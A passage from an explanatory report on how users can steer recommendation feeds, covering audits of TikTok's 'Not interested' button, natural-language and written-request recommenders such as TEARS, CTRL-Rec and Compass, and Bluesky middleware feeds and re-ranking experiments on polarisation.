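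| Pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure did not differ significantly from that of accounts with no viewing history. Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 full experiments, five for each topic. "Not interested" reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten of them, and the two worked about equally well in the other five. The accounts watched each video before pressing the button, so pressing it often outweighed the effect of watching.

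In the final stage, some accounts began watching their topic again while others with the same history kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a "relapse" if an account that resumed watching then received significantly more videos on the topic than its counterpart that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
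| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The button therefore had a more lasting effect than skipping, but later viewing could still override it. Part of its advantage may be that an account that sees almost no betting videos has few chances to start watching them again. Five experiments per topic are too few to establish how much the topics differ.

Real users are less persistent than these accounts, which rejected every video on one topic and showed no other interests. Kaplan and colleagues therefore do not dispute users' reports that the button was useless. A statistically significant reduction can still disappoint someone who expected the topic to disappear.

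Some coverage has overstated the findings. Scott writes in *Your 'Not Interested' Button Is Lying to Your Users* that topics reappeared minutes after a tap, but this happened on accounts that had resumed watching them. Scott also describes a Mashable reporter who spent years pressing "Not interested" on TikTok videos about weight loss. She changed every setting she could find, and months later she was still seeing advertisements for the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Her experience shows how frustrating the controls can be, but it is weaker evidence about whether the button works, because platforms usually choose advertisements with a separate system.

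Audits also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated tests of TikTok's personalisation three years later and found that the situation had changed significantly. Data the researchers obtained under EU privacy law also suggested that TikTok may have ignored some of their accounts' likes and follows. If so, researchers could wrongly conclude from such tests that liking a video has no effect on anyone's feed.

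### Why few people use the controls

Platforms publish little about how many people use their controls, but 24 per cent of Gauthier and colleagues' participants already used X's chronological feed. Fewer people may regularly edit topics or reject posts, because doing so takes repeated effort, whereas choosing a feed is a single decision. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research on several platforms which found that people rarely adopt such controls, because they are hard to use or do not work well.

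Some controls are hard to find. TikTok users reach "Not interested" through the "Share" menu or by long-pressing the video. The Mashable reporter found the setting for weight-management advertisements under "Other", in a menu several taps deep. Instagram has been testing ways to make Your Algorithm accessible outside the settings, including a pull-down gesture in the main feed and buttons below each Reel. If use then rises sharply, inconvenience was a large part of the problem.

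Social Media Today offers a different explanation, predicting without figures that people will ignore Your Algorithm because they want an app to work without any effort. It also argues that Meta is betting on low use, since people who changed their recommendations might spend less time in the app. Mosseri writes that giving people more control is in the company's interest. Both could be right if a few dissatisfied users stay because they can adjust their feeds while everyone else leaves the settings alone.

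Platforms can also make a choice tiring to maintain. EU law requires very large platforms to offer a feed that does not use profiling (see "What the law requires"). DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* argues that most have made this option "hardly accessible or non-sticky". A non-sticky setting goes back to the default, so the user has to change it again.

Low use also makes the controls harder to build. When Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" in 2022, Meta (2022) said the new buttons gave it far fewer data points than the billions of examples it gets from likes and other interactions. It had to train a model to predict people's preferences from this limited data. The company later renamed the buttons "Interested" and "Not interested" (Meta, *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed*, 2022).

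### Steering by watching and liking

People also steer their feeds without using the controls. Cen's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms* describes an experiment in which 750 people used a custom music player. The researchers told some of them that the system learned from likes and dislikes, told others that it learned from how long they listened to each song, and gave the rest no information. They also told half the participants that their behaviour would shape their own recommendations, and the other half that it would only contribute to general data about preferences. Apart from small changes in wording, everyone saw the same interface and songs.

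Both kinds of information significantly changed what people did. For example, they used likes and dislikes more often when they expected personalised recommendations. In a survey afterwards, many said they often adjust their behaviour in this way on services such as Spotify and TikTok. Cen reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

Strategic behaviour makes implicit feedback harder to interpret. Cen gives the example of a Spotify user who skips a song they like because they don't want too many similar ones. A system that counts the skip as dislike is wrong about the song, but it may still recommend fewer similar songs, as the user wanted.

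Steering recommendations by choosing what to watch can take a lot of time, while pressing a button takes seconds. Earlier audits of YouTube found that automated accounts received fewer conspiracy videos after watching many videos that debunked conspiracy theories. Users may also be mistaken about what works, as Masood and colleagues' test of likes on TikTok suggests.

Some users try to change other people's feeds too. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to do this. Organised campaigns have encouraged people to engage with posts and books by marginalised authors in the belief that algorithms suppress them.

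Fedorova and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when such campaigns can succeed. In the model, the recommender has too little information about users to learn every pattern in their ratings, so it keeps only the strongest. Suppose 100 people rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, while ten others do the opposite. Each pattern's strength (its singular value) is the square root of the number of people who share it, so it is 10 for the popular book and about 3.2 for the niche one. If the system drops patterns weaker than 4, it learns nothing about the ten readers' taste and recommends the popular book to them as well.

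If ten of the 100 help by rating the niche book 0.9, the weaker pattern's strength rises to about 4.1, so the system keeps that pattern and the niche readers get their book. The helpers still get the popular book because they rated it higher. If they had rated the niche book above 1, the system would have wrongly classified them as niche readers.

The researchers also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where people record and review books. They changed the records as if 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books had promoted ten niche ones. A recommender trained on these records served the niche readers significantly better, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. But few real campaigns could recruit so many people. The platform may also benefit, since a campaign against its algorithm creates more engagement. Fedorova and colleagues note that bots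 and organised negative reviewers can influence other people's recommendations in similar ways.

### When later behaviour contradicts an instruction

Trattner, who researches news recommenders, imagines someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps recommending articles about the illness. Trattner asks why last month's behaviour should carry more authority than a deliberate request today. His proposal has three main requirements:

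- **Persistence:** an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it. Reading one related article should not end it.
- **Targeting:** users should be able to suspend one inferred interest and keep the rest.
- **Explanation:** the platform should explain how it chooses recommendations afterwards.

He also wants the scope and duration of each request to be clear. Seeing a topic less often, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests. A pause on recommended disaster videos should not hide a local newspaper that the user follows, or stop anyone from finding its coverage through search. Platforms can still use behaviour to adjust how they apply softer requests, such as "show less", if they make this clear.

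The ranking score shows why it is hard to guarantee that a control's effect will last. In the first section's example, the clip scored 1.86 and the documentary 1.77. Suppose Ruth asks for fewer clips, and the platform subtracts 0.5 from every clip's score. The clip falls to 1.36, and the documentary ranks first. If the platform then halves the deduction every week, only about 0.06 is left after three weeks. The clip is ahead again by 1.80 to 1.77, although Ruth still wants fewer clips.

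Keeping the deduction at 0.5 would not solve the problem. If Ruth watches a few clips on a bad night, the expected viewing time for the next one may rise from 0.5 to 0.7 minutes. At 4 points a minute, this adds 0.8 to the clip's score, and it ranks higher, with 2.16 points to 1.77. A rule that removes clips before ranking, or limits their number, would work no matter what she watched. Trattner's first requirement needs a rule of this kind, while a "show less" request could remain a term in the sum.

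A firm rule makes classification errors more serious. If Ruth excludes "war", the filter may also remove a documentary about medieval trade because it includes a siege. Trattner accepts that topics overlap and classification will be imperfect, so he wants the app to show how it interpreted a request and let the user correct it.

His exception for deliberate changes raises the same problem as the case of Alice, who told her assistant to refuse unhealthy food and later asked for it anyway. Ruth could pause clips on Sunday and lift the pause at midnight on Monday. If lifting the pause took effect only the next day, as with the screen-time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, Ruth could still change her mind, but a choice she made when most tired would not take effect right away.

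Trattner wants audits to check whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. Kaplan and colleagues' copied accounts could test both. For example, two accounts with the same history could exclude betting videos for a month, and one could then read a single article about betting.

### Reasons to let instructions fade

Many requests concern something temporary. Someone who asks for basketball posts during a game probably doesn't want them all summer, and a ban on spoilers is useless once the person has seen the programme. People also forget their settings. A reader who blocks election news during a bitter campaign could miss news about the next election without realising why.

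Preferences also change. Jasmine Barnett, the accountant in Wolfe's article, welcomed breakup videos at first. If she had asked for them, a request that never expired would have made her problem worse. A system that keeps following a user's first instruction has the same weakness as one that judges everything by the user's initial preferences.

These are good reasons to set an end date, but not to let behaviour override an instruction before then. Your Algo's options of one, three or seven days fit Trattner's proposal if the request holds for the whole period.

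Hayes says that if people engage with many of the posts they asked for on Threads, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them. A request for more basketball can therefore have a permanent effect, even after it expires. A request for fewer clips is harder to reinforce this way, because someone who sees few clips has little chance to reject them. When that request expires, Ruth's older viewing may bring the clips back. The app could instead ask her whether to renew the request.

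## Steering a feed with written instructions

Some platforms, such as Facebook and Threads, accept written instructions, so a user can explain that she likes medieval history but wants long documentaries instead of clips. A recommender can treat the instruction as a description of the user, as one more term in the ranking score, or as a lasting goal to compare with what she watches.

### Profiles in plain language

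Radlinski, Balog and colleagues at Google proposed in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) that recommender systems represent each user by a short text instead of an embedding. One model would write the text from the person's ratings or viewing history, and another would rank items using only that text. The researchers call a text "scrutable" if it is short and clear enough for the person to check and edit. Deleting a line would remove its influence completely, which deleting a label from Instagram's list of interests may not do.

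In their invented example, a summary of a film fan's ratings mentions a liking for prison films and a dislike of romantic comedies, and the system suggests *The Green Mile* and *The Waterboy*. The fan removes the line about prisons and explains that they dislike drunken antics, not refined romantic comedies. The new suggestions include *Roman Holiday*. Ruth could likewise write that she watches clips when she is tired but wants documentaries, which her viewing history would never show.

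Radlinski and colleagues also caution that many people struggle to describe their taste beyond phrases such as "I like sci-fi", so they may find it easier to choose between ready-made descriptions. They add that users of early information-filtering systems who edited their own keyword profiles failed to improve their results.

Later systems put parts of the proposal into practice. *A Survey of Controllable Learning* (2024) describes LACE, which lets people edit their profiles by selecting or deselecting concepts. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) presents a system that writes profiles from users' reviews. Because the average review gave 4 stars out of 5, most profiles listed only things the person liked. The profiles also omitted tastes that people rarely mentioned in reviews.

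Penaloza, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *TEARS*, combined text with behaviour. A language model summarises up to 50 of a person's ratings in about 170 words. One network turns the summary into an embedding, another does the same with the ratings, and training brings the two embeddings close enough together that the same final stage can turn either into recommendations. The system then mixes them:

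z = α × z(text) + (1 − α) × z(behaviour)

Editing the summary changes only the text embedding. Suppose one number in these lists reflects interest in short clips, and Ruth's viewing gives 0.8 while her edited summary gives −0.6. The combined value is −0.6 with α = 1 but 0.52 with α = 0.2, so at the lower setting the app still treats her as someone who likes short clips.

The table shows how much accuracy recommenders lose by relying on text. The accuracy score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when items that people later rated highly appear near the top of a list of 20.

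| What the recommender used | MovieLens | Netflix | Goodbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.264 | 0.540 | 0.176 |
| Text only, trained separately | 0.253 | 0.491 | 0.153 |
| Text only, trained alongside behaviour | 0.272 | 0.509 | 0.160 |
| Best mix of text and behaviour | 0.282 | 0.544 | 0.179 |

The separately trained text model, which is closest to the original proposal, scored 4 to 13 per cent lower than the behavioural model. On the Netflix and Goodbooks data, it did worse than a simple count of the genres each person had liked. The mixture beat behaviour alone on all three datasets, though only slightly on Netflix.

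GPT-4 edited these summaries in place of real users, for example by swapping a person's favourite and least favourite genres. The recommendations moved in the intended direction, and moved further when α was higher. Accuracy was best at a middle value of α, so giving edits their full effect reduces accuracy somewhat. Even when GPT-4 replaced only one sentence with a few words about a plot or theme, a matching item that had ranked between 100th and 500th typically rose by tens of places.

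Asking for less of something was harder. A summary containing only "less" and a genre tended to promote that genre, because the text still mentioned it. Penaloza and colleagues avoided this by subtracting the text embedding from the behavioural one, but the software must first detect that a request is negative.

### Testing edits on subtler wishes

In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in a standard embedding model. When they added a sentence to a user's profile saying the user did not want a certain kind of film, the model usually ranked such films higher than before. A language model that read the profile and predicted a score for each film did better, so they used it for their main tests.

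These tests covered 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies", from a website where viewers report upsetting scenes. For each one, the researchers added a sentence to the profiles of ten MovieLens users and compared how the model ranked 100 films before and after. Half the films matched the genre or warning. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the chance that a randomly chosen matching film ranks above a non-matching one.

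| Sentence added to the profile | Genres | Content warnings | Content warnings, with every film labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to see these films | +11.0 | +3.2 | +12.1 |
| Does not want to see these films | −6.5 | −1.7 | −17.2 |

Asking the model to avoid films in which the dog dies changed the figure by only 0.1 points. The model was given only a title and a short description of each film, which may not mention the dog. Once the researchers labelled the films, requests to avoid upsetting content had ten times the effect. The problem was therefore mostly a lack of information about the films, which a platform could supply. The model was also a small one from 2024, and larger models have more information about individual films.

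The edits did little damage to the rest of the profile. Zhou and colleagues took the 50 films that an edit should have affected equally and checked how far it moved the one the person watched next in the ranking. In three of four situations the film moved by less than one place, and in the fourth it fell by about three. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) reports a similar check on profiles based on data from the clothing retailer H&M. Two language models judged that at least 98 per cent of edits to a colour or type of clothing left the other preferences intact.

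An edited profile has to affect every stage of the recommendation pipeline. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a live system that gives people's edits lasting precedence over inferred interests while keeping the existing ranking models. Randomised tests indicated that sourcing, placement and ranking all helped show people content that matched the interests they had added.

### Adding a request to the ranking score

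Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, keep the behavioural profile and make the request a separate term in the ranking score. They start with the usual weighted sum of predictions, here called f, for user u and item i:

base score(u, i) = Σ wₖ × fₖ(u, i)

If the user makes a request r, the score becomes:

new score(u, i, r) = base score(u, i) + w_control × v(u, i, r)

The base score mostly reflects revealed preferences. The new term v estimates how satisfied the user would be with the item given the request, so it reflects a stated preference. The weight w_control determines how much the request counts.

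A language model could estimate v by reading the request beside a description of every item, but a platform with millions of items would need millions of model calls for each request. Carroll and colleagues use language models in advance to train something faster:

1. One language model invents requests that MovieLens users might make, from "need something short" to complicated combinations of genres, decades and exclusions.
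2. Another rates how well randomly chosen films fit each request, from 1 to 5. The researchers average the ratings by the probability the model gives each one, so a 60 per cent chance of a 4 and a 40 per cent chance of a 5 count as 4.4.
3. They train two embedding models on 220,000 of these judgements. One model, f, represents the user and request, and the other, g, represents the item. Training adjusts them until v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i).
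4. The system stores the item embeddings, so each request needs only one new embedding.

Training a fast model to imitate a slow one is called distillation. The result is a two-tower model with the request on the user's side, fast enough for candidate generation. Ruth's request could therefore bring in documentaries that a model trained on her late-night viewing would have left out. However, v imitates a language model's estimate of what fits the request, which no viewer has confirmed.

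In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues combined ranks instead of raw scores, because this worked better. They suspect that the two kinds of score were distributed very differently between 0 and 1. Suppose Ruth asks for "long history documentaries" and the app has four candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted engagement | Fit with request | Average score | Engagement rank | Request rank | Average rank |
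|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank clip | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Siege clip | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Hanseatic League documentary | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Castle documentary | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 |

Averaging the scores leaves the candidates in order of predicted engagement, as if Ruth had made no request, because the engagement predictions differ by up to 0.70 and the fit scores by at most 0.10. Averaging the ranks gives both sources the same range and puts the Hanseatic League documentary first (a lower number is better). But ranks hide how well an item fits. If the app had no history documentaries, the closest match would still rank first for her request, even if it fit poorly.

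With unequal weights that add up to 1, the calculation is:

combined rank = (1 − w) × engagement rank + w × request rank

The Hanseatic League documentary comes first whenever w is above 0.4. In the study of real users described below, Carroll and colleagues set w_control to 0.995. If the weights added up to 1, engagement had a weight of 0.5 per cent, but it could still decide between films that fitted a request about equally well. In a list of 87,000 films, a lead of 10,000 places on engagement would outweigh a 50-place deficit on the request.

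### How well CTRL-Rec worked

The first test measured how much requests can change a set of recommendations. In each trial, the researchers picked two MovieLens users at random and tried to make the first person's top ten films resemble the second's. They compared the best combination of genre and decade filters they could find with a system that also accepted written requests. A language model wrote these requests and retried up to three times based on the results.

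Filters alone closed much of the gap. Requests reduced the remaining gap by 30 per cent for the most similar pairs of users and by up to about 45 per cent for less similar ones. Real users would probably steer less precisely, because the language model had the target list, while Ruth doesn't know in advance which documentaries she is looking for.

The second test involved 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films using filters alone and eight minutes using both filters and written requests, in varying order. The first four rows of the table show average answers on a seven-point scale, and "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

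| Measure | With written requests | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations were easy to control | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Could express preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Took a lot of effort | 3.6 | 3.4 (n.s.) |
| Films marked "Interested" | 16% | 14% (n.s.) |
| Films already watched | 5% | 15% |

Some participants described a mood that fitted no genre, and one asked for films to watch with a partner. Another started with a detailed request, then made it vaguer to leave room for surprises. Participants felt more in control. The study had only 19 people, too few to show that requests have no effect on engagement. The participants were mostly film enthusiasts in their twenties and thirties, and nobody checked whether they later watched or enjoyed the films.

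*Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (2025) describes a three-month live test that compared written commands with ordinary options for negative feedback on the homepage of a large Asian shopping platform. Performance improved most, by 3.3 per cent, among people who had previously given negative feedback 20 to 49 times.

### Prompting reflection while people watch

CTRL-Rec relies on Ruth to make a request, but she may not think about what she wants while one clip follows another. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts people to think about what they want. A user names a subject and chooses "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands the subject into a list of points, which the user can edit, and the extension compares upcoming videos with the list.

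When the extension cannot determine whether a video matches, it asks the user and uses the answer to refine the list. If the user dislikes a video, the extension may suggest a new preference. From time to time, it summarises what the user has been watching.

Because YouTube has no field for these instructions, the extension works around the recommender. It deletes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before they appear. If fewer than 6 per cent of the videos from the past 48 hours match a "See More" preference, it searches for suitable videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them so that YouTube will recommend more. If that fails, it inserts a matching video itself. Playing and liking videos turns a stated preference into implicit feedback, the only kind of evidence YouTube can be relied on to use.

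Barua and colleagues tested Compass with 15 people over ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight used the full version. The other seven could also write preferences and filter out unwanted videos, but they got no prompts. After the first adjustment, they had to press a button whenever they wanted the extension to steer YouTube again.

| Average per person | Full version | Version without prompts |
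|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Times the extension imitated viewing to steer YouTube | 21.5 | 5.9 |
| Watched videos that matched a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on such videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

The prompts clearly led people to adjust their preferences more often. Most of these adjustments were quick answers about whether a video was a good example, and only 10 of 92 involved editing or renaming a preference by hand. One person who received no prompts forgot the extension existed.

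It is less clear that reflection produced the better feeds. The full version also steered YouTube automatically and inserted 107 videos, so it might have done almost as well without asking users anything. The gap also narrowed over the study, as the share of matching videos rose by about 6 percentage points per session in the group without prompts and hardly changed in the group with them.

A video counted as "matching" if a classifier linked it to a subject the person had named. Participants labelled 408 video-preference pairs to test the classifier. About a fifth of its matches were wrong, and it missed about four in ten videos that people considered relevant. Compass uses a similar method to recognise suitable videos, which may have favoured it in the comparison.

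Users of the full version reported significantly more control over their feeds. They also rated their time as better spent, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive. They recruited participants, mostly students and young professionals, through personal connections and paid them $80. The ten-day study was also too short to show whether people keep answering the prompts once the novelty wears off.

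The full version displayed 506 interactive notifications, about 14 per session, although most were small labels beside a video. People swiped past 72 per cent of them and gave usable feedback on 16 per cent. They answered more often when the extension's confidence about a video was low (34 per cent) than when it was high (9 per cent), which suggests that it could drop many of the high-confidence notifications. Participants rated the two versions similarly for ease of use, and one said that Compass wasn't "taking over too much of the experience". However, they were paid to take part, and unpaid users may have less patience with the notifications.

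Nearly all the preferences people wrote were about topics, such as football or AI-generated videos. Few were about variety, pace or compulsive use, even though the extension showed people summaries of their habits. If Ruth asked for history, she would get more history clips, because YouTube Shorts has no 50-minute documentaries.

### Requests that software misreads

A system can misinterpret a request that is clear to the person who wrote it. "Star Wars" may mean one film, a series or everything set in that universe, and two people who ask for something "funny" may want different films. Compass had trouble with broad subjects. When its language model expanded "lifestyle" into healthy eating, sleep and stress management, the extension matched videos the person had not meant. Comparing videos with only the name of a preference was more accurate, but Barua and colleagues kept the expanded lists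 because people could inspect and correct them.

Language models also make mistakes about the items they recommend. In a trial by Radlinski and colleagues, someone wanted films in which the murderer is involved from the beginning. A model recommended *Se7en* on the grounds that the film reveals the killer at the start, when it actually does so much later. A viewer who hasn't seen the film can't tell that such an explanation is wrong, so it can make a bad match look like a good one.

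These designs cannot meet some wishes even if the software understands them perfectly. On reflection, Ruth wanted documentaries on most nights and fifteen minutes of clips when she is worn out. CTRL-Rec scores each item separately, so it can rate a clip highly on a tired evening if it has data on the time and her state, but it cannot keep track of the fifteen minutes. Carroll and colleagues leave requests about the make-up of a whole feed, such as half of one kind and half of another, to future work. Zhou and colleagues likewise did not test requests such as a limit of two films a week. A platform would need a separate rule or timer to handle such requests.

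### Private wishes in writing

Users can reveal more in a written request than through their behaviour. Someone who skips videos about drinking may be bored by them, but a person who writes "I'm trying to stay sober, so hide alcohol" has disclosed the reason. Several of the content warnings in Zhou and colleagues' tests concern eating disorders, miscarriage and suicide, and the people who most need such filters may be the least willing to put that need in writing. A request that names only the subject to hide, and not the reason, is nearly as useful to the recommender.

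*Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024) mentions privacy as a possible benefit of editable profiles, since people can remove what they do not want a system to use. But deleting a sentence may not delete the viewing records behind it, and a model could write the same sentence again. Radlinski and colleagues suggest that people could keep their profile elsewhere and decide which services may see it. However, a tool that works for the user may also share information. Compass sends its requests for text to OpenAI's models, and some of these requests list the subjects a person wants to see or avoid and what has recently appeared in their feed.

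### Who decides how much a request counts

If the platform in the example above set w to 0.2, the prank clip would have a combined rank of 1.6 and the Hanseatic League documentary 2.6, so Ruth's feed would stay in the same order as the engagement ranking. She would see that the app had accepted her request, but she would not know whether it had misunderstood her, had no suitable documentaries or had given her words too little weight.

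If the company sets w_control by A/B tests that measure time spent, and documentaries shorten Ruth's sessions, a low value will score better. Carroll and colleagues point out that a platform could let users set the balance themselves. A slider would at least show Ruth whether more weight changed her feed, if the platform did not limit its range.

Heavy use of a control doesn't prove that it works. In a live test described in *Shape Your Feed* (2026), people clicked 3.3 per cent more often on an interface with feedback buttons suited to the post they were viewing. The buttons alone did not significantly improve the feed, but the full system, which also interpreted and carried out requests, made it more relevant. An auditor could compare rankings before and after a request, as Zhou and colleagues did, but would need the platform's cooperation or many test accounts. Users who don't trust the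 platform's weights can instead look for someone else to rank their posts, as people on Bluesky do when they choose a custom feed.

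## Letting users choose who ranks their feed

Researchers use "middleware" to mean third-party software that users choose to rank or filter content and that sits between them and the platform. The idea became prominent through a group of scholars that Stanford University convened in January 2020 to study the power of Google, Facebook, Amazon, Twitter and Apple, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*. The group published its proposal that November. Its leader, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, told ProMarket (2020) why he thought middleware would work better than antitrust law. Stanford HAI reports his political concern that private companies had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide which information to amplify or suppress.

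In *The Future of Platform Power*, Keller (2021) imagines people choosing a child-friendly version of Facebook from Disney, or adding labels from a trusted fact-checking service to Google News. On the podcast Capitalisn't, Fukuyama described a light version of middleware, which only adds labels to what the platform shows, and a heavy version, which shapes everything the user sees. He expected fierce resistance to the heavy version.

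### Open protocols and browser extensions

Bluesky, a microblogging platform similar to X, has let users choose who ranks their feeds since 2023. It runs on the AT Protocol, an open set of rules for exchanging posts. Anyone can make a "custom feed" by using their own server, or someone else's, to collect public posts and put them in order. When a user opens the feed, the Bluesky app requests the list from that server and displays it. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) calls this the first large-scale example of middleware for recommendations.

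On platforms that do not open their ranking to outsiders, researchers use browser extensions. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains that the extension captures the feed before it appears on the screen, gives the posts new scores and displays them in the new order. This works without the platform's cooperation, but the extension has little access to posts that the platform did not send. If Ruth's app sends 70 clips and no documentaries, reordering them will not help her. These extensions also do not change the mobile apps, where most people use social media.

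### MySky, stage by stage

MySky is a personalised feed on Bluesky whose settings panel lets users adjust each stage of the ranking. Its makers include Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University.

The first stage collects candidate posts from four sources. In the settings shown in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026), accounts the user follows have a weight of 30 per cent, and posts those accounts liked have 20 per cent. Authors and topics the user has liked before have 25 per cent, as do popular posts from the whole network. Raising one weight lowers the others. Another slider sets the maximum age of posts, from a few hours to a week.

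The second stage gives each post two main scores. One, from a two-tower model, estimates how likely the user is to engage with the post, for example by liking or replying. The other measures how "constructive" the post is. Reasoning, curiosity and respect raise this score, while scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity lower it (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026, *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed*). Posts that express anger or strong disagreement can still count as constructive.

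Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and MySky takes their weighted average. A sarcastic attack on a historian scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, while the historian's patient reply scores 0.4 and 0.7. With the default equal weights, the reply ranks higher, by 0.55 to 0.50. If the user gives engagement 70 per cent of the weight, the attack ranks higher, by 0.62 to 0.49. MySky also has a slider for political content.

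The last stage lowers the scores of repeated authors and topics, and users can adjust these penalties too. A panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows where each post came from and how each part of the ranking affected its position. AT Protocol's *MySky* adds that users will soon be able to describe the feed they want in their own words.

MySky's makers report more than 60,000 daily users, which would be about 6 per cent of Bluesky's daily users if Willison's (2026) April figure of roughly a million still holds. The 60,000 figure does not show how many users have moved a slider, and those who haven't are using the makers' default balance. Users can change how much constructiveness counts in the ranking, but they can't change how it is defined.

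### Ranking by written intentions and by values

El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, built a tool that creates a Bluesky feed from a written description. It works in four steps:

1. **Planning:** a language model turns the description into a list of sources and a list of things to include or limit. The user can edit both.
2. **Sourcing:** the system fetches recent posts from the chosen accounts, feeds, hashtags and searches, and looks for new ones every 30 minutes.
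3. **Curating:** a language model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the user's wishes, and the system drops every post that scores 0.
4. **Ranking:** the system ranks the posts separately by relevance, recency and popularity, then combines the three rankings with weights that the user selects.

Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Reviewers compared a sample of posts with the users' instructions. They judged 70 per cent relevant and 16 per cent irrelevant, and thought the system should have excluded another 7 per cent. Bonsai doesn't learn from likes or replies, and one participant was pleased to be able to use them without worrying about how they would change the feed.

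The feeds also took work. Four people kept refining theirs and thought the effort worthwhile, and five were satisfied after few changes. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave it up or built a different one. One of them had asked for posts by people nearby, but Bonsai had no data on accounts' locations. All but one of the participants were academics, who may find it easier than most people to describe their interests in writing.

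In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) let people rank posts by values instead of topics. They took 145 values from six research frameworks, removed those that software could not recognise in a single post, and merged those that usually appeared together. This left 78, including wisdom, cheerfulness and equality. Their browser extension collects about 70 posts from a user's X feed, and a language model rates each post 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) for each value the user has selected. Each post's score is a weighted sum of these ratings, as in the value-based feed described in the first section, and the user sets the weights with sliders. Re-ranking takes five to ten seconds.

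The score adds up the selected values, so selecting more of them changes which kinds of post rank highly. If every weight is 1, a post that weakly expresses five values scores 5, while a post that strongly expresses just one scores 2.

In an experiment with 257 people, some could choose from all 78 values and others only from the values in one of the six frameworks. People gave "Equality" an average weight of 0.50 when they had a single framework, but only 0.07 with the full list. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the longer list let people express themselves more precisely, for example by choosing "Tolerance" instead. The result also fits Slovic's findings on constructed preferences, since the weight people gave to equality depended on what else they could choose. Participants used the extension for only ten minutes, so the experiment cannot show which weights they would have kept.

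### Experiments with rankings chosen by researchers

Larger experiments have measured how re-ranking affects people's political attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports one with 1,256 X users, which ran for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers left everyone's feed unchanged for the first three days.

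A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. A browser extension moved posts with at least four of these attitudes far down the feed for one group and inserted more such posts for another. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed. The extension removed no posts, but few people scrolled far enough to reach the ones it had moved down (Stanford University, 2025).

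| Difference from the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to such posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. Likes, reposts and time spent on X did not change significantly.

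In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankings on 9,386 people for up to six months around the same election. Their extension changed the feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit together. The table shows the effects on an index of hostility between Democrats and Republicans, in standard deviations. "N.s." again means not statistically significant.

| Ranking | What it did | Change in hostility |
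|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion | n.s. |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar posts | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | n.s. |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats | n.s. |
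| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources, matched to the user's interests | −0.044 |
| All five combined | | −0.027 |

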